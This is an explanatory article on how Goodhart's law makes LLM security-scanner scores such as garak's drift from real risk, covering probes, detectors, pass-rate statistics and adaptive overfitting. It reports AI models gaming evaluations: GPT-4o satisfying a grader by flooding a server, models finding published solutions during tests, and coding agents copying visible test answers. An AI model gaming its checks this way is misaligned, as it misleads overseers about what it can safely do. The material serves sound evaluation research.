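# Goodhart's law and the gaming of AI security scanners

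## How a language-model security scanner produces a score

A language-model security scanner is a program that sends many attack prompts to a model, or to an application built on one, and automatically scores the replies. People can often get language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to produce output that their developers meant to prevent, such as malware, slurs or private data. Finding these weaknesses by hand is slow and takes scarce expertise, and the model may change soon afterwards. A scanner does a cruder version of this work without supervision and reports the results as percentages.

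Those percentages are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer who scans a model, repairs whatever failed and scans again is using the score as a target, and the score can rise without the model becoming any safer to use. How that happens depends on what the score counts.

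### One scan, from prompt to log

garak is a free, open-source scanner that the chip company NVIDIA maintains. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, "red teaming" being the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a tool that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses what comes back. The current release has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page.

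To start a run, garak wraps the target in a component called a *generator*, which only needs to return text when given text. The target can be a bare model on the developer's own computer, a commercial model behind a paid interface, or a finished application with its tools and filters attached. A scan of a finished application measures the model, its instructions and its guardrails (separate filters that screen inputs or outputs) together, so the same model can score differently in another product.

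The scanner then runs its *probes*, each a test made of one or more attack prompts aimed at a single kind of failure. Some of garak's probes request malware. Others hide a request in an encoding such as Base64, or insert text meant to override an application's instructions (prompt injection). One probe checks whether a coding assistant recommends software packages that do not exist, because a criminal could register the invented name and wait for victims. Another contains 666 "jailbreak" prompts, which members of online communities wrote to bypass models' restrictions. Models rarely give the same reply twice, so garak requests five replies to each prompt by default.

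An optional component, the *buff*, can alter prompts before they reach the target, for example by lowercasing, paraphrasing, translating or encoding them. Buffs turn a short list of prompts into a longer one with little effort, though every variant is derived from the original list.

*Detectors* are rules or classifiers that each check the replies for one sign of failure. Garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* page gives a missing refusal and a successfully decoded message as examples. The simplest detectors search for keywords. The detector for invented packages looks up each recommended name in the public software repository, and others use small machine-learning models trained to recognise features such as toxic language. All detectors misjudge some replies. Finally, an *evaluator* turns the detectors' results into a count for each pairing of probe and detector.

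A small scan in garak's *Reading the results* guide shows that a score depends on the detector as well as the probe. A single profanity probe collected 20 replies from GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. One detector, a keyword list of animal-themed insults, matched none of the replies, so garak printed a pass, 20 out of 20. A second detector, a list of insults about mental disability, matched three of the same 20 replies, and garak printed a fail, 17 out of 20. Scores from different probes are also not on the same scale, and garak's *FAQ* warns against comparing them.

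garak keeps two records of a run. The report file holds every prompt, every reply and every verdict. The *hit log* holds only the failures, and it can be long: in a run that Derczynski and colleagues made against a version of GPT-3.5, it came to 11,426 entries. One entry comes from a probe that tries to make a model deny that a prime number is prime. It contains the exact question (whether 7253 is prime) and the model's full reply, which denied it and offered 19 and 383 as divisors. It also gives the name of the detector, "DontStartNo", from which a reader can guess the rule. A developer who opens the log therefore has the precise wording that caused each failure, the precise wording of the failure itself, and a good idea of what triggered the flag. An accompanying script picks out the probes and prompts with the most hits. For someone fixing bugs this is just what is needed. It is also close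 to an answer sheet for the next scan, if the next scan asks the same questions.

### Attack success rate and pass rate

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that the detector counts as successful. The *pass rate* is one minus that share. Suppose a probe has 40 prompts and collects five replies to each. If the detector flags 30 of the 200 replies as successful attacks, the attack success rate is 15% and the pass rate is 85%.

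The same 30 hits can describe two different models. One might fail on six prompts every time and withstand the other 34, while another might fail on 30 prompts once in five tries each. An attacker who retries would get through with 15% of the prompts on the first model and 75% on the second. garak's *Reporting* page makes this point about garak's own headline figure, noting that a jailbreak that works one time in five is a working jailbreak, even though the pooled rate records it as only 20%.

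garak therefore reports a further number, hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k tries at a prompt succeeds, averaged over the prompts. It borrows the estimator from a 2021 method for grading computer-written code. For a prompt with n replies of which c are hits,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. The fraction is the probability that k replies drawn at random from the n contain no hit. A prompt that failed once in five replies scores 0.2 at k = 1, 0.4 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 5.

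Other tools use the stricter count for their headline score. The software company Red Hat offers a garak-based assessment, and its guide, *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, defines the attack success rate over unique prompts. A prompt counts as unsafe if any attack technique gets it through, however many other attempts failed. A score of 15% is hard to interpret without knowing which of these denominators was used.

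garak also prints a confidence interval when it has at least 30 results to work with. It recomputes the rate on many random resamples of the results and shows the range that covers 95% of them. For 30 hits in 200 replies that would be roughly 10% to 20%. The interval reflects the limited number of replies and, where garak has figures for a detector's accuracy, the detector's mistakes. It does not widen to allow for attacks that are missing from the list. garak can condense the results further into grades, although its creators reject the idea of using it as a benchmark.

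### Fixed prompts and generated prompts

Some probes send the same text every time, and others compose their prompts during the scan. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) call the first kind static attacks, which come from a ready-made dataset, and contrast them with attacks that a second language model writes during the scan. A probe is adaptive when it also uses the target's replies to choose what to send next.

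garak has all of these. Many of its probes follow a set plan, and Derczynski and colleagues concede that a set plan can make an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what a model might receive. Their remedy was a probe built around an attacking model. They took conversations in which people had provoked toxic replies from a chatbot, and fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate the human side. During a scan this attacker reads each reply from the target and writes the next message. It drew toxic language from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for the open model OPT 6.7B. garak can also retrain the attacker on its own hit logs, so that old successes feed new attempts.

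Other probes search for an attack by trying inputs on the target and improving them. Several of these have a "cached" version, which saves time by replaying strings that an earlier search found. A scan with the cached version is static, so readers cannot tell from the name of an attack method in a report whether the attack was adapted to the model under test.

A newer feature is between fixed and adaptive. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* guide separates an attack's technique, such as role-play, from its intent, the behaviour it is meant to elicit. The user picks the intents when starting the scan, and garak inserts short descriptions of them into the technique's template. The combinations can be new to the target even though the template and descriptions stay the same. The feature was still experimental in July 2026.

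In Red Hat's assessment, one model writes varied requests in each category of harm, and the scanner first sends them to the target unaltered. If the target refuses a request, the scanner tries stronger attacks in stages. It starts with hostile system prompts, then uses translation (into Chinese by default), and then uses an attacker model that rewrites the request based on the refusals it has received.

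An advantage of fixed prompts is that a change in the score between scans reflects a change in the system, apart from random variation in the replies. When the prompts vary, part of any change in the score may come from the different prompts.

### Other open-source scanners

Three other open-source tools do comparable work: PyRIT from Microsoft, Giskard from the company of the same name, and CyberSecEval from Meta. Brokman and colleagues ran all four against the same models in 2024. They found that the tools share a design, a list of attackers each paired with an evaluator that judges the replies, but produce very different results. The table gives the study's figures for jailbreak attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

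| Scanner (2024 version) | Main approach of its test suite | Jailbreak prompts | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | string matching | 802 | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | pattern matching | 251 | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | language models | 310 | 9% |
| Giskard | language models | 90 | 7.8% |

The target is the same in every row, but the prompts and detectors vary, and detector errors account for some of the spread. A developer could have reported that GPT-4o withstood either 92% or 45% of jailbreaks, and both figures would have come from a reputable tool.

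The versions in that study are now out of date. Brokman and colleagues described garak as centred on static attacks, but its developers now advertise static, dynamic and adaptive probes. PyRIT, which had no formal report format in 2024, now has a command-line scanner that runs packaged test scenarios. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* documentation lists among them a family named after garak, for attacks hidden in encodings. According to Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* page, version 3 of Giskard generates a test suite from a developer's plain-language description of an agent. It also ships with a ready-made dataset of prompt injections.

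CyberSecEval has stayed closer to a conventional benchmark. According to Meta's *Introduction* to version 4, the suite covers insecure code, prompt injection and help with cyberattacks, and a new part measures how well models repair vulnerable software. The suite also counts false refusals, which are harmless requests that a model turns down. Attack prompts alone cannot measure these refusals, and a model that refused everything would pass nearly all such prompts.

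### Where scans sit in practice

Vendors recommend scanning at almost every stage of a product's life. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* page, which describes a scanning service for its cloud customers, recommends scanning when a team chooses a base model, when it upgrades or fine-tunes that model, and before deployment. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* adds scheduled scans after release. Teams also have reason to scan after changing the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives its model, because the change can alter replies as much as a new model can.

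Some organisations make the scan a condition of release. Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* tells organisations to adopt a policy that no new agent goes into production until it passes a scan. Software can enforce such a rule. Many companies run each code change through an automatic pipeline that builds and tests it, and a scanner can be one of those tests. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, gives a worked example that wraps PyRIT in a program that ends with a pass or a fail. Under its sample settings, an agent passes only if it has no critical findings, has at most three high-severity findings, and withstands more than 70% of attacks. Developers can run quick scans on their own machines as often as they like, but full scans need someone's approval.

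After a blocked release, the developer checks the log for the prompts that got through, then trains the model further, rewrites the system prompt or adds a guardrail, and runs the scan again. NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI*, a published recipe for companies, likewise includes a garak evaluation, further training on curated data, and guardrails around the deployed model. There is nothing improper in this, and engineers treat every other kind of failing test the same way. But the developer repeats the cycle until the score is good enough, and the scan may use the same prompts each time. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* tells security teams to keep adding new techniques to their attack library and not to rerun one static set indefinitely. It also tells them to compare each scan with earlier ones, which is easiest when the set has not changed.

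### The pass rate and the underlying risk

The scanner records a model's replies to a finite set of prompts. The measured pass rate is the share of those replies that the scanner's detectors did not flag, and anyone with the report file can recompute it.

The underlying risk is how likely the system is to fail, and how badly, under the attacks it will actually face, including ones nobody has written yet. In principle, one could multiply the probability that someone tries an attack by the probability that it works and the harm that follows, then add up the results for all possible attacks. But nobody has a complete list of attacks. Derczynski and colleagues call the vulnerabilities of language models an open class, impossible to list in full even for a single model.

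In the earlier example, a developer who eliminates all 30 hits raises the pass rate from 85% to 100%, or 200 out of 200. The scanner reports the same score whether the repair changed how the model handles that whole kind of request or only taught it to recognise those 40 prompts. The underlying risk falls a good deal in the first case but stays about the same in the second.

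## What counts as gaming a scanner

A repair that covers only the scanner's own prompts is not necessarily gaming. A team can inflate its score without meaning to, and some narrow repairs are worth making.

### Goodhart's law in two wordings

Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, then one of its economists, to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. As he recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?*, he found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, since it could expect to steer the money supply with interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down, as broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much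 of this to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest. He also noticed that in other countries the measure of money that broke down most was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned the observation into a joking footnote for a conference in Australia in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording: any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", from her paper on audits of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

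Goodhart's version is easier to apply to a scanner because it describes a relationship between two things. Here, the regularity is that models with higher pass rates tend to be harder to attack. This may well hold among models whose developers have never run the scanner. A company puts pressure on the regularity when it makes the pass rate a condition of release.

The 1975 wording is false if read as a universal claim. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, a blog post, reports a counterexample from the writer Noah Smith. Governments made food workers wash their hands because hand-washing was correlated with less disease, and the correlation still holds because hand-washing prevents disease. A scanner pass rate can likewise remain a useful measure after it becomes a target, to the extent that the developer raises it in ways that also make real attacks fail.

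### Four ways for a score and a risk to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which often occur together. In each, someone wants one thing (the goal) but acts on a measurement of something else (the proxy). For a developer who scans a model, the goal is low underlying risk and the proxy is the pass rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, uses the same four mechanisms to compare problems with benchmarks and problems with safety training.

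*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure and a choice. In the simplest model the proxy M is the goal G plus random error:

M = G + error.

A developer who picks the version with the highest M selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. In a scan, the error comes from randomness in the replies, the detectors' mistakes and chance in which prompts are on the list. If quality and error both follow bell curves, and error accounts for half of the variance in scores, then on average half of the gap between the winner's score and the average score is error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no measure is exact.

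In that model the winner is still better than average, so choosing by score does some good. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that, as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme differences in quality, choosing strictly by score goes from useful to useless, and then to harmful. An AI model that has memorised the probe list would have an extreme error in its score.

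*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range of scores fails at the top of it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose a scanner collects 1,000 replies from each model, and its detector catches every bad reply but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If a weak model gives 400 bad replies, the detector will also raise about six false alarms, so nearly all its hits are real. For a strong model that gives only two bad replies, there will be about ten false alarms, so most of the hits are false. The pass rate is still a good guide to which model is safer, but a developer who tries to push the strong model from 98.8% to 100% will mostly be teaching it to avoid harmless wording that triggers the detector.

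*Causal* Goodhart comes from changing the system, whereas the regressional and extremal variants need only a choice among existing versions. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the measure without adding to what the students know. A filter that rejects the exact text of a scanner's prompts has much the same effect. Once the developer installs it, a refusal is evidence only that the filter contains that text, whereas before it was some evidence that the model could recognise a harmful request.

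*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. Suppose a customer will buy only chatbots that pass 95% of garak's tests. The vendor wants the contract, and because the probes are public, fitting the product to them may be the easiest way to reach 95%. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Attackers also have goals of their own. They can read an open-source probe list too, and if they expect developers to have fixed everything on it, they have good reason to try something else.

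The same filter can fall under either of the last two headings. If the developer who installs it relies on the score himself, the case is causal, and he misleads only himself. If a vendor installs it to satisfy a customer, the case is adversarial, though the score is equally misleading in both cases.

### Five ways to raise a pass rate

Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law explain why a scanner's score can stop reflecting the risk it is meant to measure. Anyone judging a team's improved score also needs to know what the team or the model did.

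| What happened | How the probes came into it | Did anyone mean to raise the score? | Effect on underlying risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | Often revealed the weakness | Possibly | Falls, for other attacks of the same kind too |
| Selection by repeated scanning | Supplied scores that decided which versions survived | Usually, but by legitimate means | Falls less than the score suggests, or not at all |
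| Accidental contamination | Got into the training data, exactly or as close copies | No | Uncertain |
| Deliberate tuning to the probes | Developers read them and fitted the system to them | Yes | Often changes little |
| Loophole exploited by the tested model | The model found a way around the test while taking it | No person did | Does not fall |

Readers can rarely tell from a published score which row applies. NVIDIA reports that safety training raised an open model's garak-based security figure from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The figure is the percentage of probes on which the model did better than average, not a pass rate. If the training taught the model to resist attacks in general, this was a real fix. If the training data overlapped with garak's probes, some of the gain came from contamination, and if the team tried several training runs and kept the best,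 some came from selection. The increase could reflect any mixture of the three.

Selection is easy to confuse with contamination because both let information about the test into the product. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes them. In what it calls adaptive overfitting, developers keep evaluating and adjusting settings, so the benchmark influences their decisions without any test item entering the training data. Each time a team keeps a change because the score went up, the product becomes slightly better suited to those particular probes, even if nobody has read the prompts.

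Contamination can happen even if the developer never runs the scanner. Derczynski and colleagues trained garak's attacking model on a public collection of red-teaming conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. They acknowledged that this data had become "somewhat stale". Many developers had already used it to train their models out of bad behaviour, so a target had probably been trained on these conversations as examples of what not to say. The remark concerns data for training an attacker, but it applies at least as strongly to a probe that sends prompts directly from a public dataset. The developers may not have been thinking about garak, but by using the data for its obvious purpose, they made it less useful as a test.

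*GuardNet* (2026) reports a much starker contrast in its tests of filters that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. One widely used filter had a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 examples new to it, the filter scored 0.000, meaning that it detected none of the attacks. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, which may be right. But a drop to zero also suggests that the new examples were of a different kind from those the filter was built to catch. If so, the comparison exaggerates the effect of contamination.

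Derczynski and colleagues also expected deliberate tuning. They wrote that defenders work to score highly against known vulnerabilities without worrying about whether the protection generalises. A developer with a hit log can write a filter for each prompt that got through, or add those prompts to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer. But conscientious developers also train on prompts their model failed on, so an observer might be unable to tell tuning from a real fix until someone tried other attacks of the same kind.

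The last row of the table is the only one in which the tested model itself does the gaming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its records of past tests for this kind of gaming. Hamin and Edelman presented the results for CAISI in November 2025. By their definition, a model cheats on an evaluation when it "exploits a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and how the evaluators implemented the task, and so solves it "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

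CAISI divides such cases into two types. In *solution contamination*, the model finds the answer during the test, such as by searching the internet for a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen even when the test is newer than the model. In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so GPT-4o got the credit. Grader gaming succeeded in at least 4.8% of the logs from that benchmark, and solution contamination in at least 0.3% of those from a set of hacking puzzles. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

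In these tests the model was trying to complete a task, while in a security scan it does well by not complying. The nearest equivalent to grader gaming would be a reply that complies with the attacker's request in a form the detector misses. A chatbot that only returns text has few other ways to game the scan, but an agent with internet access could in principle look up an open-source scanner's probes and detectors. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a sufficiently capable agent could also produce work that evaluators find harder to assess. More tests might then not help, because the agent could weaken the evaluation faster than people improved it.

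### Three hard cases

Some jailbreaks, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts that garak includes among its probes, circulate so widely that attackers just paste them in. Suppose a team blocks one of these texts word for word because real attackers keep sending it. The block stops real attacks, even though it looks like the crudest kind of tuning.

How much the filter helps depends on how common the blocked text is in real attacks. Suppose the text always works, every other attack works 20% of the time, and the text makes up 10% of real attacks but 30% of the scanner's prompts. Blocking it lowers the attack success rate in the scan from 44% to 14%. Among real attacks, the rate falls from 28% to 18%, or to 20% once the people who relied on that text switch to other attacks. The scanner's pass rate therefore rises by 30 points, while the success rate of real attacks falls by only 8 to 10. The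 team was right to add the filter, which is a real but very narrow fix. It would be wrong to present the 30-point rise as evidence that the system resists jailbreaks in general.

A different team trains its model on all of a scanner's prompts in one family, such as requests disguised by an encoding, and the model then passes the whole family. If "the whole family" means the scanner's list, this result is weak evidence, because the model has already seen every item. Suppose, though, that the team also tries encodings that the scanner lacks, and the model withstands those as well. Then the team has not overfitted to the probes, since the improvement carries over to other attacks of the same kind. (How often that happens is a question for experiments.)

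Even if the fix is real, the team has contaminated its test by putting the scanner's prompts in the training data. If a later update weakens the model's resistance to encodings in general, the model may still pass the prompts it has memorised. The team should keep the fix and find new prompts. The result also doesn't show how the model handles attacks outside the encoding family, such as role-play, although a pass rate averaged across families will go up.

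A team can inflate its scanner score without ever looking at the probes. Suppose it builds fifty versions of a model, has someone else scan them, and ships the one with the best score. The team has not trained on a prompt, written a filter or tried to deceive anyone, and it probably wouldn't think of this as gaming. The winning score is still too high, because picking the best of fifty favours luck as well as quality. Most of the winner's lead may be luck if the versions differ only in the random numbers that started their training, but a good part of it is real if some versions had much better safety training than others.

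Scanning the winner again would remove some of the luck, since a version that got lucky in its replies would probably be less lucky the second time. But it may also have been lucky in the prompts, if it happens to resist those on the list better than similar prompts elsewhere. A second scan with the same prompts will reproduce that advantage exactly. This team behaved the most innocently of the three, but readers of its score have as much reason to want a test with new prompts as readers of the other teams' scores.

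### Whether intent matters

Two companies could release models with identical parameters even though one trained on a scanner's probes on purpose and the other did so by accident, because a dataset it bought contained them. Both models would get the same score, apart from random variation, and the same attacks would defeat both. A customer who took the score as a sign of safety would be equally wrong about either model. If a score is valid when it supports conclusions about the underlying risk, the developer's intent doesn't affect its validity.

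CAISI takes a similar view of models that cheat. In its background to the findings, NIST judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, because that determines what the test is supposed to measure. A model can therefore cheat without breaking a rule or understanding that a solution was unwelcome. The same reasoning applies to developers, who may follow every rule of a scan and still get a score that doesn't reflect what the scan was meant to measure.

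Some definitions emphasise motive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of AI companies, describes Goodhart's law as what happens when actors optimise for a compliance metric instead of the outcome behind it. That fits the vendor with the 95% contract well, but the team with fifty versions less well. It is an awkward description even of Goodhart's own case, in which British banks wanted market share and had no particular interest in the Bank of England's indicator.

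Intent still matters, partly because it is evidence about scores that nobody has checked. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how much effort goes into optimising the proxy, and that effort is usually greater when someone sets out to raise a score than when it rises by chance. Such a person will also adjust when the test changes, whereas a contaminated dataset stays as it is.

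An experiment with coding agents suggests that intent also affects which remedies work. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build prediction programs. The agents could see one test set with its answers but not a second, hidden set, and a simulated user kept asking for a better score on the visible one. In a small trial with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all ten runs reached 100% on the visible test, while accuracy on the hidden one stayed near 81%. In the main study of 13 agents and 34 tasks, 403 of 1,326 runs exploited the visible answers, mostly by copying them or training on them. Stronger pressure from the user moved the first exploit from about round 20 to round 4.

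The user in these runs asked only for improvement. A developer who tells a coding agent to make a failing scan pass, and leaves the hit log in the same folder, creates much the same situation. The system could end up tuned to the probes without anyone having decided to tune it. In a further test, Chen and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to exploit the answers, and the share of runs that exploited them fell from 100% to 8.3%. Telling agents and employees what the score is for is therefore well worth doing. But an instruction can't correct for choosing the version that scored best out of fifty by luck, or remove old test prompts from a dataset that a model has already learned from.

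## How repeated scanning uses up a test

A developer learns most from the first scan with a set of probes. Later scans with the same probes are weaker evidence of how the system handles attacks in general, because the developer has changed the system in response to earlier results. How quickly the evidence weakens depends on the number of probes and scans, and even more on how much detail each scan reports to the developer.

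### A clean first scan

Suppose a scanner has 200 probes, each a single prompt sent once, and a new system passes them all. The system may still be vulnerable, because one that fails on 1% of such attacks would pass all 200 about 13% of the time.

If nothing has gone wrong in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. For 200 clean probes, that limit is 1.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this statistical rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations without complications.

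The derivation is short. A system that fails on a share p of attacks passes n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well once n exceeds about 30. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 clean probes.

All this rests on four assumptions, and a public scanner breaks most of them:

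- *The probes are a random draw from the attacks that matter.* A public scanner's probes are mostly attacks that somebody has already published and that are easy to automate.
- *The probes are independent.* Forty prompts sent five times each produce 200 replies, but if a prompt tends to get the same result every time, they are worth little more than 40 observations, for which the limit is 7.5%. If the 40 prompts are variations on a few templates, they are worth fewer still.
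- *The detector catches every failure.* If it misses half of them, the limit doubles.
- *Nobody has tuned the system on these probes.* This can be true of the first scan, unless the prompts were already in the training data. It is rarely true of the second.

Better sampling and better detectors would help with the other problems. Tuning is harder to avoid because developers cause it by using the scanner as intended, and it gets worse with every cycle.

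### Choosing among versions by total score

The mildest case is a team that sees only its total score, like the one that builds fifty versions of a model and ships the winner. Suppose every version withstands exactly 90% of the attacks from which the scanner's 200 probes are a fair sample. The standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points,

so about two-thirds of the versions will score between 88% and 92%. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the fifty will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the true rate. The winner therefore scores about 4.8 points too high, close to 95%. (The bell curve slightly exaggerates the effect here, and an exact calculation gives about 4.5 points.) All the versions are equally good, so the winner's whole lead is luck.

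*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the gap between a winner's score and its performance on new data the "winner's curse". The standard advice for avoiding it, given in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is to keep the test set in a "vault" and take it out only at the end of the analysis.

The error grows slowly with the number of versions. Choosing the best of 1,000 versions instead of the best of 50 raises it from 4.8 points to 6.9. The error shrinks as the test gets longer. With 10,000 probes, the score of the best of 50 versions would be only 0.7 points too high.

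In practice the errors aren't independent, because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of roughly 0.6. The same correlation among the fifty versions would cut the winner's error from 4.8 points to about 3.

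Real versions, unlike these fifty, also differ in quality. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for the best training settings, which repeatedly choose by a validation score. It measured how often a search ends with settings that do worse on new data than others it had already found. In about 60% of the searches, this did not happen at all.

### Feedback on each probe

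A developer with a hit log is in a very different position, because he knows which prompts got through. Take one version with the same true pass rate of 90%, and suppose it fails 20 of the 200 probes. The developer copies the 20 failed prompts into a table and installs a filter that refuses any input on it. The next scan reports 100%. (Since replies vary, a prompt that passed by luck the first time may fail the second time, but the developer could put all 200 prompts in the table to begin with.)

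Nothing else about the system has changed, so it still withstands only 90% of new attacks of the same kind. Applying the 3/n rule to the second scan would put the failure rate below 1.5%, but the true rate is 10%.

A longer test doesn't help. With 10,000 probes, the table would need about 1,000 rows, which a computer can easily handle, and the score would still be 100%.

| How the developer uses the scan | Error with 200 probes | Error with 10,000 probes |
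|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of 50 equally good versions by total score | 4.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Blocks the exact text of every failed prompt | 10 points | 10 points |

Few developers would rely on such a crude filter alone, but most repairs work partly like a lookup table because the developer chose them for fixing those 20 prompts. *Benchmaxxing* (2026), a post about benchmarks by the security company CrowdStrike, points out that this happens even without any training.

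### The theory of adaptive data analysis

Many cases fall between the best-of-fifty team and the developer with the lookup table. Adaptive data analysis studies these cases, where each question an analyst puts to a dataset may depend on the answers to earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) sets out the basic problem. An analyst has a random sample of n items and asks for m averages over it, one after another, hoping that each will be close to the true average in the population. A scan score is such an average, with probes as the items.

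If the analyst fixes all m questions before seeing any answers, the largest error grows roughly as

√(log m / n).

This is the situation of the best-of-fifty team, which built all its versions before it saw a score. If each question may depend on the earlier answers, and the analyst gets exact averages every time, the worst-case error grows roughly as

√(m / n).

Going from 50 scans to 5,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.5 and the second by 10. A test must be about twice as large to stay accurate for twice as many adaptive questions, but it needs only a little more data if the questions are fixed in advance.

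An attack on competition leaderboards shows how the larger error arises. In machine-learning competitions, entrants submit answers to a set of test questions and see their score but not the correct answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) imagine an entrant who knows nothing about the subject and submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers. Each list scores about 50%, with small differences due to luck. The entrant discards the lists that scored below 50% and, for each question, takes the majority answer among the rest. The remaining lists match the correct answers on this test slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k random lists and n questions, the final entry beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), but the entrant would still be guessing on any other questions.

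A team could do something similar with a scanner without any bad intent. Suppose the team tries fifty small edits to its system prompt one at a time, keeps every edit that raised the score, and combines them. If most of those edits raised the score only because a few replies happened to come out right, the lucky gains can add up, and the score can rise further than it would if the team had kept only the best edit.

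Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data in a follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, and set half aside as a test. Their simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can do better than 50% on coin flips, but this one scored over 63% on the test half. The analyst had used only one correlation per attribute from the test half, in a single round of decisions.

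The same paper gives a way to measure how much the detail of the feedback matters. If k bits can record everything the developer has learned from the test so far, those results could have led to at most 2^k different systems. The chance of a badly misleading score on the next scan is therefore at most 2^k times the chance on a fresh test.

For a fresh test of 10,000 independent probes, the chance that the score is off by more than 5 points is less than one in 10^21. A total score on that test takes about 13 bits to record. After a developer has seen five such scores, the chance of a 5-point error on the next scan is at most about 4%, but after six there is no longer any guarantee. A list of which probes passed can take up to 10,000 bits, so a developer who reads it loses the guarantee after one scan. With 200 probes, seeing a single total score removes even the guarantee against 10-point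 errors.

These are worst-case results. When a guarantee lapses, the score may be badly wrong or still accurate, and most developers aren't trying to extract as much as they can from a test. Both groups of researchers also devised ways to recover much of the lost accuracy by limiting or blurring the feedback. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage ordinary reuse does.

### Reused tests that held up

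The experiments have been surprisingly reassuring. For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, often tuning them on the same test pictures they used to report results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new classifiers on them.

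Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress. The ranking stayed almost the same, and the better classifiers tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting had caused the drop, the later classifiers should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

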